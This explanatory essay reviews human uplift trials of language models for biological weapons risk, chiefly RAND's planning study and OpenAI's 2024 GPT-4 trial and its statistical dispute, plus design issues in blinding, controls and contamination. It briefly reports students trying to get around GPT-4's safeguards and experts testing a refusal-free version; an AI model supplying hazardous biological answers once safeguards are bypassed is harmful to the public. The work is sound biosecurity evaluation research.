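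### A strong finding and a careful caveat

The report's first key finding about language models is that "biological weapon attack planning currently lies beyond their capability frontier as assistive tools". Near the end, Mouton and colleagues write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". A reader who sees only the first statement will think the trial produced a much stronger result than it did.

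The scores alone cannot support the first sentence. They show that twelve teams produced flawed plans, and that the plans were about as flawed with a model as without one. Mouton and colleagues listed possible reasons for this that had nothing to do with the models' abilities. The participants may not have known enough to imitate real attackers, or the exercise may have made it hard to write a realistic plan. Either could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous. Their other explanation was that biological attacks are very hard to plan, and they noted that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years had used a biological weapon.

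If nearly everyone fails a task this hard, it is difficult to tell who had better help. Newer trials still have this problem. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), people used either a new model called Beam or an existing one, Kimi K3, to help them plan how to reconstruct a virus. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero.

Mouton and colleagues also read all the chat logs. They found some "unfortunate" outputs, including a discussion of which pathogens could kill many people and a cover story for obtaining one. But they judged that these outputs generally repeated what was already online, and they saw no answer that gave a team a meaningful advantage. These findings support the claim that these two models didn't help these teams much, but they don't establish the models' limits, particularly for LLM A, which often declined to answer. Mouton and colleagues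 admitted that they had not measured how far the task exceeded the models' abilities, and that the next generation of models might be able to do it.

Walsh quoted RAND as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack. He thought this might be an overstatement, because the trial had tested only whether people could write a plan.

Less than two years later, RAND published a paper by different researchers who reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, questioned three models from 2024. They reported that the models gave accurate guidance on a laboratory task relevant to producing dangerous viruses, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, since Brent and McKelvey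 used newer models and asked about laboratory work instead of planning. Brent and McKelvey also had no control arm, so their dialogues do not measure uplift.

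## The OpenAI trial of 2024: one hundred people and a disputed significance test

OpenAI published its own trial on January 31, 2024. It asked individuals narrower questions that had correct answers, whereas RAND had asked teams for complete attack plans. OpenAI also recruited more than twice as many people as RAND, kept graders from knowing who had used the model, and disqualified anyone in the control arm who used AI. Most of the argument about the trial has been over a footnote, in which the company conceded that a simpler analysis would have found a statistically significant effect instead of the null result it reported.

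### Two cohorts and two versions of GPT-4

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly split each group in half, so that 25 people had GPT-4 and the internet and 25 had only the internet. Participants with GPT-4 could use it as much or as little as they liked.

Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had worked on the RAND trial, wrote five research tasks. Each covered one stage of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing enough of the agent), formulation (preparing it for use) and release. Every task involved a different agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan. Participants did the tasks in random order in a supervised session of up to five hours. The median time was about three hours, and two of the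 100 participants did not finish.

The trial measured the accuracy, completeness and innovation of answers, each on a scale from 1 to 10, as well as the time taken and how difficult participants found each task. An expert from Gryphon with a doctorate in virology scored the answers against a detailed rubric, a second expert confirmed the scores, and a language model checked them again. The human graders did not see whether an answer came from someone with access to GPT-4.

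The accuracy score treated each task as a chain of steps, so someone who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. This is realistic, since an early failure makes the whole process fail. But Walsh pointed out that a person who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as a person who found nothing useful. If GPT-4 mainly helped people with the later steps, the score might not reflect that help.

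The two cohorts received different treatments. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered hazardous questions directly, and they used it in a secure facility where staff confiscated their phones and a proctor watched their screens. The students had the standard GPT-4, because OpenAI considered the research version too sensitive to give them. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and students spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards. The research version also gave longer lists and was more likely to cite sources, some of which did not exist.

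Any difference in uplift between experts and students could therefore come from their training or from the model they used. OpenAI also warned against comparing the cohorts because the students, whose median age was 25, were older and better educated than it had intended. Around half the students used language models every day outside the study. OpenAI describes in-person monitoring only for the experts, so contamination was probably a greater risk among the students.

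### Small gains in accuracy and completeness

| Measure | Experts with GPT-4 | Students with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points higher | 0.25 points higher |
| Completeness | 0.82 points higher | 0.41 points higher |
| Innovation | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Time taken | No saving | No saving |
| Self-rated difficulty | No significant difference | No significant difference |

None of these differences was statistically significant in OpenAI's analysis. The gain in completeness is also hard to interpret because it may partly reflect how much participants wrote down. Language models write long, detailed answers, while a person searching the web may find a detail and leave it out. Graders may also have guessed from a long answer that a model had helped. Innovation scores were low in both arms, perhaps because well-known techniques were enough for the tasks.

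The search histories of participants without GPT-4 showed that published protocols and troubleshooting advice were easier to find than OpenAI had expected, which left less for the model to add. Even so, on magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 scored about as well as experts without it.

An average can hide the most important result, whether anyone got close to a workable answer. In principle only a 10 on accuracy meant success, but OpenAI treated 8 or above as concerning and counted how many people scored that high. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every task, but no difference was significant. OpenAI also counted how many tasks each person completed at that level. Experts with GPT-4 completed more, by an amount OpenAI called moderately large but not significant. A threshold of 7 gave similar results. Too few people scored 9 or 10 for those thresholds to be informative,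 except on ideation.

### How the correction works in numbers

OpenAI compared the two arms on all five measures, for all five tasks, in both cohorts. That implies 50 tests, although the company does not state the number. Each was a one-sided t-test, which compares two averages and, in this case, counts only a difference in favor of the model as evidence.

Fifty tests need some kind of correction because, if GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level would be about 92%. The Bonferroni correction lowered the threshold for each test to 0.05/50 = 0.001, and none of OpenAI's tests met it. The company added in the footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had "only assessed total accuracy" and so had made no adjustment.

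Both statements can be true of the same data. OpenAI's report does not give the spread of the scores in its text, so suppose that experts' scores on a single task had a standard deviation of 2.0. A person's average over five tasks varies less, because good and bad luck partly cancel out, so suppose its standard deviation was 1.3. With 25 people in each arm, the standard errors are:

one task: 2.0 × √(2/25) = 0.57 points

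average of five tasks: 1.3 × √(2/25) = 0.37 points

An uplift of 0.88 points on one task is then about 1.6 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.06. The same uplift in the average is about 2.4 standard errors, and p falls to about 0.01. So testing the tasks one at a time would already have hidden the effect, even without a correction. The correction then makes the threshold much harder to reach:

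| Number of tests | Threshold for each | Smallest significant difference in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (experts' average accuracy) | 0.05 | 0.62 points |
| 2 (average accuracy in each cohort) | 0.025 | 0.74 points |
| 10 (average of each measure in each cohort) | 0.005 | 0.99 points |
| 50 (each measure, task and cohort) | 0.001 | 1.20 points |

In this example, the experts' 0.88 points would be significant in the first two rows and not in the last two. The rows differ only in how many other questions the researchers asked. On a single task, an uplift would have to reach about 1.85 points out of 10 to be significant after correction for 50 tests.

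The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than it needs to be when the tests are correlated. Someone who gives an accurate answer will usually give a fairly complete one, so tests of accuracy and completeness tend to produce false positives together, and the chance of at least one false positive is lower than it would be for independent tests. *Etymologia* (2015), a short note on the method's history, records the criticism that the correction is too conservative, particularly with many tests.

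A more refined correction might not have helped. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guide for drug companies, describes the Holm procedure, which is more powerful than Bonferroni. Holm tests the smallest p-value against the Bonferroni threshold and relaxes the threshold for the next only if the first passes. No result in OpenAI's trial passed the Bonferroni threshold, so none would have passed Holm's. Methods that account for the overlap between tests might have done better, but the larger problem was that OpenAI did not prioritize the decisive question over the others.

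### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, the most vocal critic, had already called for something like clinical trials of AI. In a February 2024 post, he argued that OpenAI should not have used the Bonferroni correction, which guards against researchers trying many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reporting the one that succeeds. This study, he wrote, had an obvious question from the start: "does using an LLM make people more accurate?" OpenAI should have combined the accuracy scores and run one ordinary test, which the company acknowledged would have been significant. Marcus said that as a peer reviewer he would have told OpenAI to "revise and resubmit". He thought the company had underreported the risk, probably through inexperience.

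He also pointed out that more experts scored 8 or above with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, which he compared to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. On formulation, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that level, compared with one of the 25 without it. He suggested this could mean that experts were four times as likely to succeed with the model. He also wrote that a null result cannot prove there is no effect, that 25 people per group was a very small sample, and that even a reassuring result for GPT-4 would not apply to its successor.

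The coin comparison exaggerates the evidence because coin flips are independent, while the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance put slightly better researchers in the model arm, they would tend to do better on every task. With a modest correlation of 0.3 between people's scores on different tasks, the probability of all five differences favoring the model by luck is about 10%, not 3%.

The evidence for the fourfold difference on formulation is even weaker, because it depends on the five people who scored 8 or above. If all five would have done so in either arm, random assignment would still put at least four of them in the model arm about 17% of the time. If one more expert without GPT-4 had reached the threshold, the ratio would have been two instead of four. Marcus was right that the result deserved a follow-up, but he picked one task of five after seeing the results, which is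 the practice that multiple-comparison corrections are meant to address.

He also complained that OpenAI had reported neither its p-value nor its test. OpenAI's appendix does name the tests, and the company repeated them with a second method that depends less on how the data are distributed. But he was right about the p-value, which the footnote doesn't give. The omission matters because the FDA describes 0.025 as the usual threshold for a one-sided test, so a result that passed at 0.05 might have failed by the convention of drug trials.

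The footnote is also unclear about whose accuracy it refers to. OpenAI attached it to a sentence about both cohorts but wrote of "this difference" in the singular. The news story quoted in *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* reported it as covering all participants. If so, the relevant figure is an average uplift of about 0.57 points across two cohorts that used different versions of the model. Using the invented spread above for both cohorts, the uplift would be significant for the experts alone or for all participants, but not for the students alone (0.25 points, p = 0.25).

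Walsh simplified the dispute when he wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction. OpenAI conceded this only for total accuracy, not for completeness or for the five individual tasks.

### Choosing an endpoint after the results are in

Marcus was right on the main question. Average accuracy over the five tasks would have been a sensible primary endpoint, and OpenAI put accuracy first when it summarized its findings. It makes little sense to treat evidence that GPT-4 improves accuracy as weaker because the researchers also asked people how difficult the tasks were. Medical trials also commonly combine measures. The FDA accepts an overall score that averages several parts of a patient's condition, and it requires no correction for multiple endpoints when a trial has a single primary endpoint specified in advance.

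Marcus's argument requires a main test chosen in advance, but OpenAI's report lists five measures without making any of them primary, and it mentions no preregistration. The question he thought obvious could have been tested using accuracy or completeness, average scores or the number of high scores, and experts, students or everyone together. These choices give twelve possible main analyses, all of which a reasonable researcher could defend.

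The choice of endpoint would have changed the result. The difference in total accuracy was statistically significant when tested alone, but the difference in the number of tasks on which experts scored 8 or above was not. That count is arguably closer to what a government would worry about, though it has less statistical power because it discards information. Someone who knows the results can pick the endpoint that suits them, whether a critic picking total accuracy or a company picking the count to reassure people, and then say the choice was obvious.

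Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, the FDA's draft guidance warned that analyses chosen after a trial has failed "do not yield definitive results", because a desire for success can influence the choice. Such analyses can still suggest what to test next. The same warning applies when an AI developer hoping for a null result chooses a statistical correction. There is no sign that OpenAI chose a strict correction to hide an effect, and OpenAI's disclosure in a footnote makes that less likely. But outsiders can't check without an analysis plan deposited beforehand.

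One sentence in such a plan would have prevented most of the argument, such as "The primary endpoint is experts' mean accuracy over the five tasks, compared by a one-sided t-test at the 0.025 level." OpenAI would then have had to report whether that comparison was significant as its main finding and treat everything else as secondary. To reach a verdict on the students too, it could have split the threshold between the cohorts, or tested the experts first and the students only if the first test succeeded, which needs no correction for multiple tests. If it had instead named the number of high scores as the primary endpoint, Marcus could have criticized that choice but not the null result.

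OpenAI was right that a study with so many comparisons and no primary endpoint needed some correction, and it reported what happened accurately. In its discussion, the company also expressed more concern than Marcus acknowledged, writing that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It said that with 100 people it could have detected only very large effects, and that it did not know how large an uplift would be dangerous.

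OpenAI's summary was less careful. It said that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", but a small trial that finds a difference of 0.88 points can't show that the true effect is no larger. With the invented spread used above, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.6 points, and "at most" treats the estimate as if it were the top of that interval. Anders (2024) repeated the phrase in the opening sentence of *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* went further, calling the additional risk negligible and the study "a welcome antidote" to alarm about AI, although it also reported the increases in accuracy.

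The trial is best read as suggestive evidence that GPT-4 without refusals helped experts give more accurate answers. The evidence is stronger than "not statistically significant" implies, because the natural summary of the main measure was significant on an ordinary test, and completeness also rose. It is weaker than Marcus claimed, because nobody had committed to that test beforehand. The trial showed very little in either direction about students using the standard product. None of the tests could show whether writing better answers would make someone more capable of building a weapon.

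Marcus asked for a follow-up with more experts and "a single preregistered test". OpenAI later reported another human trial in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its safety report on the successor to GPT-4. It randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a version without refusals. This corrected a serious flaw in the first trial by letting researchers separate the effect of refusals from the effect of expertise. But the company described the trial in a single paragraph, with a chart of pass rates, and rated the model's biological risk as low. The system card mentions preregistered thresholds for judging how persuasive GPT-4o was, but none for the biology trial.

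## Choosing participants, control groups and blinding

OpenAI described its GPT-4o trial in a single paragraph, which is too short to explain most of the choices behind a result. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that with the safety reports developers publish, "It's often very difficult to know what was actually done." To learn how researchers make these choices, the team approached 53 people with experience of uplift studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them about biology. Seven studies looked at worst-case misuse, and all but one were randomized trials. The median study had 110 participants, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies.

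The interviews are the best available account of how these trials work in practice, but the interviewees were a narrow group. Only one worked at an AI company, despite repeated invitations, and at least 14 worked at institutions in the United States. The interviewing team was also close to its subject, since it included people who had worked on the RAND trial and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The interviews identify problems that practitioners run into, but they don't measure how much each one distorts results.

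Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems into nine challenges and rated how far each was new to language models.

| Challenge | Rating |
|---|---|
| Measuring a threat with tasks that cover only part of it | Familiar from other trials |
| Recruiting the right kind of people | Familiar from other trials |
| Documenting a study under commercial or security limits | Familiar from other trials |
| Applying a result to later models and dates | Familiar from other trials |
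| Choosing what the control arm may use | Known, but the usual remedies fall short |
| Differences in skill at using AI | Known, but the usual remedies fall short |
| Contamination and sharing between participants | Known, but the usual remedies fall short |
| Participants' expectations of AI | Known, but the usual remedies fall short |
| Keeping the model the same throughout | New to language models |

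Two team members rated each challenge separately and a third settled disagreements, so the ratings are informed opinions. The five challenges in the lower half of the table all depend on how researchers set up the trial.

### Who stands in for an attacker

Security checks make participants even less like the terrorists they stand in for. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. It also kept the trial small, partly because each such trial teaches more people about biological weapons. Budgets also limit whom researchers can recruit. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had studied law students because practicing lawyers cost too much.

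Most trials have to choose between novices and experts. Gupta and colleagues exclude both complete beginners, who they think could not act on a model's advice, and skilled people, who they think could plan an attack without it. They are wrong to add that including skilled people would inflate the measured effect, because random assignment puts skilled people in both arms and raises both averages. If skilled people score near the top of the scale, including them would make the measured uplift smaller. A better reason to exclude them is that companies' safety thresholds mostly concern whether a model gives dangerous abilities to people who lack them.

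One argument for testing experts is that past bioterrorism has been linked to trained scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior researcher at a US Army biodefense laboratory. Experts also know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they will probably benefit from a new model before novices do. If governments wait for a trial to show novice uplift, the warning may come years after experts began to benefit.

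The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they had the means. That would be 300 people in a country of 300 million, but only 0.2 people among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. Even if a model took every one of those experts from certain failure to certain success, it would add only 0.2 expected attacks. Raising each of the 300 novices' chances by 1 in 1,500 would add just as many:

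0.2 × 1 = 300 × 1/1,500

The calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack, and that their attacks would do no more damage. Both assumptions are doubtful. But the calculation also shows that a novice trial can find no difference even if the model has added substantially to the danger, because no trial with a few hundred people could detect a rise of 1 in 1,500.

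The best design includes both novices and experts and gives them the same model. Experts are harder to compare with each other, because a recent graduate and the head of a laboratory may both qualify. Researchers can randomize experts within bands of experience. Alternatively, each expert can do one task with the model and a matched task without it, with half the experts using the model first. Nadgir's team did something similar with its five data scientists. This second method works less well for tasks lasting weeks, because people carry what they learn from the first task into the second.

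### Skill at using AI

People's skill with chatbots may not match their expertise in biology. Some biology novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues had experience testing and prompting language models. Researchers can select participants by AI skill, balance the arms on it, adjust for it afterwards or train everyone. Before randomizing participants, Hong and colleagues gave them all four hours of training with general examples unrelated to the study's tasks.

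McCaslin and colleagues warn that if only the model arm is trained, its participants may pick up some biology or chemistry along the way, which would then be counted as uplift from the model. Training everyone before randomization, including people who won't get the model, avoids this. It also lets people who find the training tedious drop out before they are assigned to an arm. The drawback is that control participants learn what the model can do but don't get to use it in the trial.

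Training participants doesn't guarantee that they will use a model well. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of participants in the model arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their equipment or cells would have been an obvious way to ask for help.

The practitioners were confident that AI skill matters, but the trials offer little support for this. OpenAI found no effect of earlier chatbot use on accuracy. Hong and colleagues found no significant sign that people with more AI experience benefited more on the one task they could analyze this way (p = 0.12), and heavier users of the models did no better on it. Both trials had too few people to settle the question, and people who use a chatbot frequently may not use it well. Researchers could measure skill more directly by asking participants, before assigning them to arms, to get a model to answer a hard but harmless question.

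### What the control arm may use

Trials differ in what they compare a model with. Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues about control arms that had basic internet search, other software or even human experts to consult. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants, so it isn't obvious what working "without AI" means.

Keeping AI out of the control arm has become harder because many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the results. OpenAI's ban on AI in the control arm covered these answers in January 2024. Zhang and colleagues had control participants use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries. These rules preserve the comparison between people with and without AI, but they make control participants search the web in a way that is becoming less common among ordinary users.

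Whether that is a fault depends on the question. Suppose novices in the earlier invented example score 5.0 with no AI, 5.8 with the models already on the market and 6.2 with a new one. The new model's uplift is 1.2 points over the internet without AI, but only 0.4 over existing models. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed the danger needs the larger figure, while a company deciding whether one more release would add to the danger may prefer the smaller one.

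Measuring only a new model's gain over existing models can hide how much scores rise over several releases. Five releases that each add 0.4 points would raise scores by 2.0 points without any of them exceeding a limit of one point per release. An interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. A trial with three arms (no AI, existing models and the new model) would measure the new model's gain over both existing models and no AI, but it would need about 50% more participants than a trial with two arms.

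Banning human help probably also makes the model look more useful than it would be outside the trial, because a chatbot partly replaces asking someone knowledgeable. Hong and colleagues let people in both arms read online forums but not post on them, and blocked email and messaging, whereas real novices could ask a stranger or a friend. Allowing such help would be more realistic, but the friend might well consult a chatbot, and researchers would have no way to tell.

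### What the model arm gets

The only challenge Paskov and colleagues rated as new to language models is that the treatment can change during the trial without the researchers knowing. One interviewee's team had planned a study around a publicly available model, which then began refusing far more requests. The team could no longer get the earlier version.

If a model update reaches everyone in the model arm at once, the comparison with the control arm remains fair, but the result applies to a mixture of versions. If people take part at different times, an update means that they don't all receive the same treatment. The interviewees wanted providers to guarantee a fixed, numbered version for the length of a study.

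Some researchers deliberately change the models during a trial. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 on day 28 of their 39-day trial. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 about halfway through, although only 11% of participants used it and it made no significant difference to the results. Both teams wanted to know what novices could do with the best AI available in mid-2025. An up-to-date selection of models suits that question, but not a developer's decision about whether to release a particular model. Participants with several models can check one against another, as McCaslin and colleagues note, so nobody can say how much of the uplift came from each.

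Researchers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. RAND left them on, and some of its teams went back to search engines after the model refused their requests. A trial without safeguards measures what would happen if the safeguards failed, which a developer needs to know when deciding how strong to make them.

Some critics object, probably rightly, that an attacker is more likely to download an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain, than to get a leading company's model with its filters off. But open-weight models tend to trail the leading ones, so a trial of today's best model without refusals gives some idea of what will soon be available to download. Such a trial can't show what someone might achieve by retraining a model specifically for biology.

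The tools and interface that participants are given also affect a trial's results. For security reasons, OpenAI gave its participants a version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web or run data analysis, so the trial may have understated how much the model could help them. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a clumsy interface discourages people from using a model, and that laboratory participants might benefit from showing the model live video of their work.

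### When participants know their arm

Although a language model has no placebo, researchers have faked AI help in simpler experiments. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which some participants falsely believed that an AI system was helping them with word puzzles. The belief made people expect to do better, and those with higher expectations solved more puzzles, though this may be partly because people who are good at puzzles expect to do well.

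In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told people that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance in a letter-recognition task, but again there was no AI. People expected to do well with the sham AI and tended to do better with it, whichever they had been told. Warning participants that a model is unreliable may therefore do little to lower their expectations.

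These effects of belief are called expectancy effects. If hope raised the model arm's average by 0.2 points in the invented example and disappointment lowered the control arm's by 0.2, beliefs would account for half of the estimated uplift of 0.8. Beliefs can also lower the estimate, if people with a model stop checking their work or people without one try harder to prove they don't need it.

Expectations probably matter less in a long and difficult trial, because believing that a model helps can make participants more persistent but can't supply a missing step in a laboratory protocol. Over the eight weeks of the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout, which is some evidence that the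 control arm had not given up. Participants have less time to revise their expectations in a session of a few hours, like OpenAI's.

Some medical trials test treatments that patients can't help noticing. In psychotherapy, both patient and therapist know that therapy is taking place. Researchers sometimes compare it with a waiting list, which can make the therapy look more effective than it is because people who are waiting may not expect to improve. It is fairer to give the control group another form of support with as much time and attention. Surgeons know which operation they have performed, and patients usually do too, although some trials use sham operations in which the surgeon makes only the incision. When researchers can't hide the treatment, they look for outcomes that belief can hardly affect, such as survival, or ask an outsider to judge the patient's recovery.

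By this comparison, Paskov and colleagues may have overstated how unusual the problem is. Uplift researchers can borrow both remedies. A count of living cells is less open to influence than a participant's own rating of difficulty, and the control arm can get a worthwhile substitute, such as an older model. Gupta and colleagues called their model "FarSite" so that participants wouldn't know which system or company they were testing. If both arms had a chatbot under such a name, one old and one new, participants could tell which arm they were in only from the quality of the answers. That trial would measure only what the new model adds to the old one, but its participants would be reasonably well blinded.

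### What researchers can still hide

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has the most thorough blinding so far. An independent statistician assigned the participants using publicly verifiable random numbers, so that nobody could secretly redo the draw. Participants worked under invented names and submitted samples under secret codes. Two coordinators, who had no part in designing the study or judging the results, collected the samples, and only they knew who had a model. Staff then tested samples from both arms together, largely with laboratory instruments.

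Blinding the investigators also protected their later decisions from bias. They were still blinded, and had already written their analysis code, when they changed the threshold for success on the virus-production task after the trial ended. Such a change would normally be alarming, because researchers who know the results can choose a threshold that favors one arm.

Written answers are harder to disguise. Zhang and colleagues found that responses from people with models were about 38 words longer on average, slightly less clear, and 22 percentage points more likely to contain step-by-step lists. The researchers concluded that people had often included the model's text. These differences could hardly have affected most of the study's accuracy scores, which came from multiple-choice questions with fixed answers. But expert graders reading essays or attack plans could learn to recognize the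 style, as OpenAI's graders may have done.

Gupta and colleagues did more to disguise the source. Besides removing direct mentions of the model, they had everyone write in the first person and use the same form. They told graders not to mark a plan down for brief bullet points if it covered the necessary steps. These are good precautions, but a common form doesn't remove every sign of a chatbot's phrasing. The team also describes its expert grading as "double-blind", a term that usually implies participants don't know their arm either.

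A simple check on blinding is to ask graders, after they have scored each answer, which arm they think it came from. If a grader reads one answer each from 200 people, 100 in each arm, random guessing would give about 100 correct guesses, and 115 or more would be unlikely by chance. Neither OpenAI nor Gupta and colleagues report doing this, so readers can't tell how well the blinding worked.

Correct guesses alone don't prove bias, because if the model helps, graders may work out the arm from the quality of the answers. A better test would take answers from the control arm, have a language model reword them without adding information, and send the two versions to different graders. If the reworded versions scored 0.4 points higher, style could account for half of an uplift of 0.8 points. This test would also detect a preference for longer answers among graders who can't tell which arm an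 answer came from, a bias that blinding can't remove.

### Contamination and sharing

Paskov and colleagues separate two ways in which the arms can mix. People in the control arm may use AI themselves, or they may pick up its advice from someone in the model arm. Either way the measured uplift shrinks, as it does when people in the model arm don't use the model. If everyone who uses a model benefits equally, then:

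measured uplift = true uplift × (share using AI in the model arm − share using AI in the control arm)

Suppose 90% of the model arm and 20% of the control arm use AI. A true uplift of one point then appears as 0.7 points on average. In the invented example, a trial needed about 128 people to detect one point with 80% power, but would need about 260 to detect 0.7 points with the same power. A modest amount of cheating can therefore make an otherwise adequate trial likely to miss the effect.

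If researchers know what share of each group used AI, they can estimate the true uplift by dividing the measured uplift by the difference between the two shares. This correction widens the confidence interval, so it can't restore the lost statistical power. It also depends on participants admitting what they did. Several interviewees recommended an amnesty at the end of a study, in which participants can confess to using AI without losing pay. The answers will probably still understate AI use, because some participants won't believe the promise.

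Researchers can better prevent unauthorized model use when they control the equipment. A proctor like OpenAI's is practical for a session of a few hours. Hong and colleagues provided restricted laptops and phones and kept the two arms in separate spaces, but their participants went home every day for eight weeks. Zhang and colleagues logged every request to the models on their own platform but could not rule out that participants used models elsewhere. They thought cheating was unlikely because most people doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers.

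Participants with nothing to gain from success have little reason to cheat, but they also have less reason to work as hard as a determined attacker. A large bonus for success would make their motivation more realistic, but it would also make a forbidden chatbot more tempting, so researchers who offer a bonus need stricter monitoring.

Removing control participants who broke the rules by using AI can create a new bias. They may be the most resourceful people in the control arm, in which case removing them lowers its average and makes the model appear more useful than it is. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and then repeat it without those who admitted using AI. Hong and colleagues did this in their trial, where four people admitted it, and their conclusions did not change.

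## Tasks done at a computer

Most uplift trials take place entirely at a computer, where participants answer questions, write plans or design something. Laboratory trials are slower and far more expensive. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, puts the cost of a laboratory trial with enough statistical power at millions of dollars.

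A computer task measures whether people can find technical information, understand it and combine it into an answer or a plan. These abilities also matter in the laboratory. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) traced many of the failures in the trial by Hong and colleagues to a step that participants did on screen before they touched any equipment.

The main thing a computer task leaves out is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to put into words. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure no manual covers. A written question can test some of that judgment by describing a failed experiment and asking what went wrong. But whoever wrote the question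 has already noticed the failure and picked out the relevant facts, which a novice in a laboratory would have to do alone.

Computer tasks also don't require anyone to obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' tests and found that the tests covered access to laboratories marginally at best, though they added that quite a lot of people already have it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and warns against directly comparing uplift on written tests with uplift in a laboratory.

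### The coverage problem

Many routes lead to a biological weapon, and each has many steps. Every step on a route has to succeed, so a large uplift on one step may add little danger if another step stops nearly everyone. But an attacker needs only one route to work, so a trial that finds no uplift on the routes it tests can't rule out uplift on the others (the coverage problem).

Suppose there are ten routes and a model gives substantial help with two of them. A trial of one randomly chosen route has an 80% chance of missing both. A trial of three has a 47% chance (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8), however many people take part. Experts would choose routes better than chance, but an attacker can choose one after finding out what the model is good at.

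*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how developers could argue that an AI system is incapable of causing a catastrophe. Testers list the strategies that could lead to one, then design proxy tasks that anyone able to carry out those strategies could do. The argument works only if the testers are about as good as real attackers at finding strategies. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks and adds that developers need accurate measurements of what different attackers can do unaided. A control arm provides such a measurement, but only for the tasks in the trial and the kind of people who took part.

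A small trial can get more coverage by testing steps that many routes share, or by testing many different tasks. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, took the second approach with SecureBio in a study published in February 2026.

### 57 novices and eight task sets

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them tasks from eight benchmarks.

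| Task set | Type of work | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in work with pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Laboratory techniques and calculations | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research literature, figures and protocols | 28 | 1.5 hours |
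| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research problems with short written answers | 20 | 6 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Programming, such as running simulated equipment | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, worked through the first six sets over two months. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the last two sets, usually one task each. Participants in the model arm could use several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once an hour they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report.

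Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after statistical adjustment. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

odds without a model = 0.05/0.95 = 0.053

odds with a model = 0.053 × 4.16 = 0.22

accuracy with a model = 0.22/1.22 = 18%

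People with models therefore answered correctly about three and a half times as often as people without them, which is still a large gain. They did better on seven of the eight sets.

| Task | Control arm | Model arm |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Programming task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

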